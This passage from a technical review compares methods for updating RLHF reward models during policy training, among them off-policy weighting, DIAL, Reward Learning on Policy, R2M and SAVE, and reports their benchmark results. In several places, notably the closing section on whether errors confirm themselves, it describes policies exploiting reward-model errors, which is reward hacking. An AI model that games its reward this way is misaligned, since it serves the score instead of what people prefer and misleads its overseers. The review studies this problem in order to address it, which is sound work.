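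Any newly trained reward model might help, because a policy that has exploited one reward model's errors meets somewhat different errors in the next. The results on timing don't settle this. Retraining every 10,000 samples did much worse than every 100,000, though retraining more often should help if drift were the whole problem. The team suspects the frequent retraining did worse because the value function was inaccurate after each reset.

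### Old pairs from other models

The weights are hard to compute for other models' responses because a developer seldom has the source model's probabilities. Even with open models, the developer would have to know which model wrote each response and with what prompt. Ackermann and colleagues leave data from other policies to future work.

One shortcut, used in a version of DPO called Weighted Preference Optimization, is to weight each response by its probability under the current policy without dividing by its probability under the source model. This is correct only if the source model was equally likely to write every possible response. In Ackermann and colleagues' six tests, Weighted Preference Optimization beat ordinary DPO three times and lost three times.

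A cruder approach uses only the text of the responses. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, pause training, have the frozen policy answer the prompts in an old preference dataset, and measure how closely the old responses resemble its answers in style. They keep 2,000 of about 75,000 pairs, which amounts to giving each old pair a weight of one or zero. They then fine-tune the reward model on the selected pairs and resume PPO. Between the first and second pause, 51% to 71% of the selected prompts stayed the same, so the selection did change as the policy changed.

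The experiments compared four ways of selecting pairs, with GPT-2 Medium as the policy and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After two rounds, all four policies beat one trained against a reward model fitted to 2,000 random pairs, winning 53% to 59% of comparisons. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all 75,000 pairs, two of the four won 55% and the other two won 41%. The rule that did best against the 2,000-pair baseline, keeping pairs whose preferred response resembled the policy's, was one of the two that lost to the 75,000-pair baseline. This is weak evidence because the policy was a 345-million-parameter model from 2019 and there were only two short rounds, but the method could use other models' responses without needing their probabilities.

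*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that changes the reward model's internal features. DIAL adds a second output to the network, called a critic, which learns to tell labelled old text from unlabelled new text. The network learns features that make the two hard to tell apart, while the reward output trains on the old labels. If good responses from both sources end up with similar features, the old labels should carry over to the new text.

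Most tests of DIAL transfer preferences between languages or kinds of text, not between model families. With English labels and unlabelled Korean, Thai or Chinese text, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. One small test addressed drift in the policy's responses during training. A Gemma 2B policy was trained on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, and after each of 20 PPO epochs DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. Averaged over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. This result may not carry over to helpfulness, because judging whether a model complied is much easier than judging which of two helpful answers is better.

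Matching the features can also go wrong when the policy has improved. Suppose half of the old responses and 90% of the policy's responses are good. If the features match exactly, half of the policy's responses have the features of bad ones, so the reward model misjudges at least 40% of them. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new text is at most the error on old text plus a term proportional to the distance between the old and new text. But training reduces only the distance between features. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network could align the wrong things, and suggest using more diverse unlabelled data.

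### Labelling the policy's responses without people

Lang and colleagues label new responses by how much they agree with each other. In the stronger version of Reward Learning on Policy, the trained policy writes 10 answers to each prompt, and a small language model groups answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group holds at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response, and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. They add these pairs to the human ones, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again from the starting model.

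On the 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2% when a simulated judge compared the responses, and from 55.1% to 57.4% when humans did. If the two runs' results are independent, those gains are about 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors.

The labels are poor. They matched the simulated annotator's choice on 59% of pairs, against 56% when the reward model chose between two answers and 52% when the policy chose. Pairs with 52% accuracy made the final policy slightly worse than plain PPO. Agreement is also a sensible guide only for questions with a settled answer. The method kept a prompt about why the sky is blue and rejected one about which fruit to add to a salad. The preferred answers were longer too, averaging 510 characters against 449, which could teach the reward model to favour length.

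A weaker version creates no labels. It trains the reward model to keep the information that two of the policy's answers to a prompt share and discard the rest. This could remove the differences the reward model has to score, though the human-labeled pairs in the same training encourage it to keep them. This version reached 49.1% with the simulated judge.

Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the stronger version, so they wrote their own implementation. It did worse than a fixed reward model in three of four tests, and its summarisation results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. These results suggest that the method is sensitive to the task, but they do not refute the original result, because Ackermann and colleagues trained smaller policies and lowered the agreement threshold from five answers to four.

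### Updating the reward model at every step

Two methods from 2026 update the reward model during policy training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's hidden states, its internal representation of each response, into the reward model's scoring layer. They found that two responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states in the policy's deep layers than two with different labels. At each step, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt form a new training pair for the reward model. Because the policy's responses become more alike late in training, an extra loss makes the scores for the same prompt more distinct.

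Only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states change, so the method adds little compute. Their method, R2M, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.9 to 6.1 points over the same algorithm with a fixed reward model, and the win rate on summaries by 6.3 points. They also prove an upper bound on the reward model's error that can be smaller with the policy's hidden states than without them, though a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

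In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SAVE, which compares each response's score with a predicted average instead of with the scores of other responses. The reward model's value head, a second output, predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Suppose it predicts 1.0 and four responses score 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5. The differences are 1.0, 0.2, −0.1 and −1.5. Early in training, SAVE discards the two responses with small differences as ambiguous, labels the first response good and the last bad, and updates the reward model to push their scores further from 1.0. The threshold for keeping a response falls during training until SAVE uses every response.

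The table shows average accuracy on six public benchmarks. The starting point was a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and each column uses responses from a different policy.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B responses | Qwen3-4B responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on UltraFeedback | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring against lowest-scoring response | 76.0% | 76.1% |
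| Group's actual average score in place of the value head | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses, as R2M does, gained almost nothing here. The researchers explain that this forces a gap between two responses even when both are right or both are wrong. SAVE did better, but it beat extra training on old data by less than a point. It is also fragile, since using the group's average score directly, instead of the value head's prediction of that average, lowered the result by about 7 points.

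Policies trained alongside SAVE also improved a little. For Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 51.7% with a fixed reward model, 52.0% with R2M and 53.3% with SAVE. A fresh policy trained against the finished SAVE reward model reached 54.2%, so the gains did not depend on training the policy and reward model together. R2M's advantage was much smaller here than in its developers' tests, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. All these differences are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts.

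### Can errors confirm themselves?

A reward model's own labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Suppose it predicts a 69% chance that people prefer response A to response B. If it labelled A the winner 69% of the time, the training updates to the two scores would cancel on average. Always labelling A the winner instead widens the gap between the scores, whether or not A is better.

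Exploits are the worst case for these methods. Suppose ordinary answers score 1, the value head predicts 1.5, and the policy finds an exploit that scores 3. Because that score is well above the prediction, SAVE would label the exploit good and raise its score further. R2M would make it the preferred response. In the Atari experiments, labels based on the true score corrected such errors once the agent used the exploit often.

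The methods have different answers to this objection:

- Off-policy correction and Krishna and Sahoo's selection use only the original labels, so a reward model can't endorse its own mistakes. They can emphasise a relevant old pair, but they can't supply one. If the starting model never wrote anything like the exploit, no choice of weights will reveal that people dislike it.
- DIAL also takes its preferences from the original labels. The danger is that it matches the policy's responses to the wrong old ones, and then scores them confidently.
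- Lang and colleagues keep the human pairs in the training data and skip prompts on which the policy's answers disagree. Agreement catches random mistakes, but a policy that has settled on an exploit repeats it, and the repeated answers then form the largest group.
- Huang and colleagues use only the extreme scores, which they consider more reliable, and freeze most of the reward model. Freezing limits how much damage a wrong label can do, while the loss that sharpens scores can make a wrong preference stronger.
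- Wang and colleagues rely on the filter and on the policy's tendency to seek out responses that the reward model misjudges. Their proof assumes this tendency and concludes that training supplies hard examples. It doesn't show that the reward model labels those examples correctly.

SAVE's benchmark gains are the best evidence that a reward model can train on its own labels without amplifying its errors, since the benchmarks' correct answers came from outside the reward model. West-of-N also gained from model-made labels, but those came from a separate preference model. However, SAVE's benchmarks mostly contain other models' responses, so they could miss an exploit that only the policy uses.

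A developer can test for that by having people label a few hundred pairs of the policy's latest responses and measuring the reward model's accuracy on them before and after each update. At the prices in the last section, 500 human labels cost $50 to $775. That many labels would be enough to detect a drop in accuracy of about 6 points, but not the gains of a point or less that papers on these methods often report.
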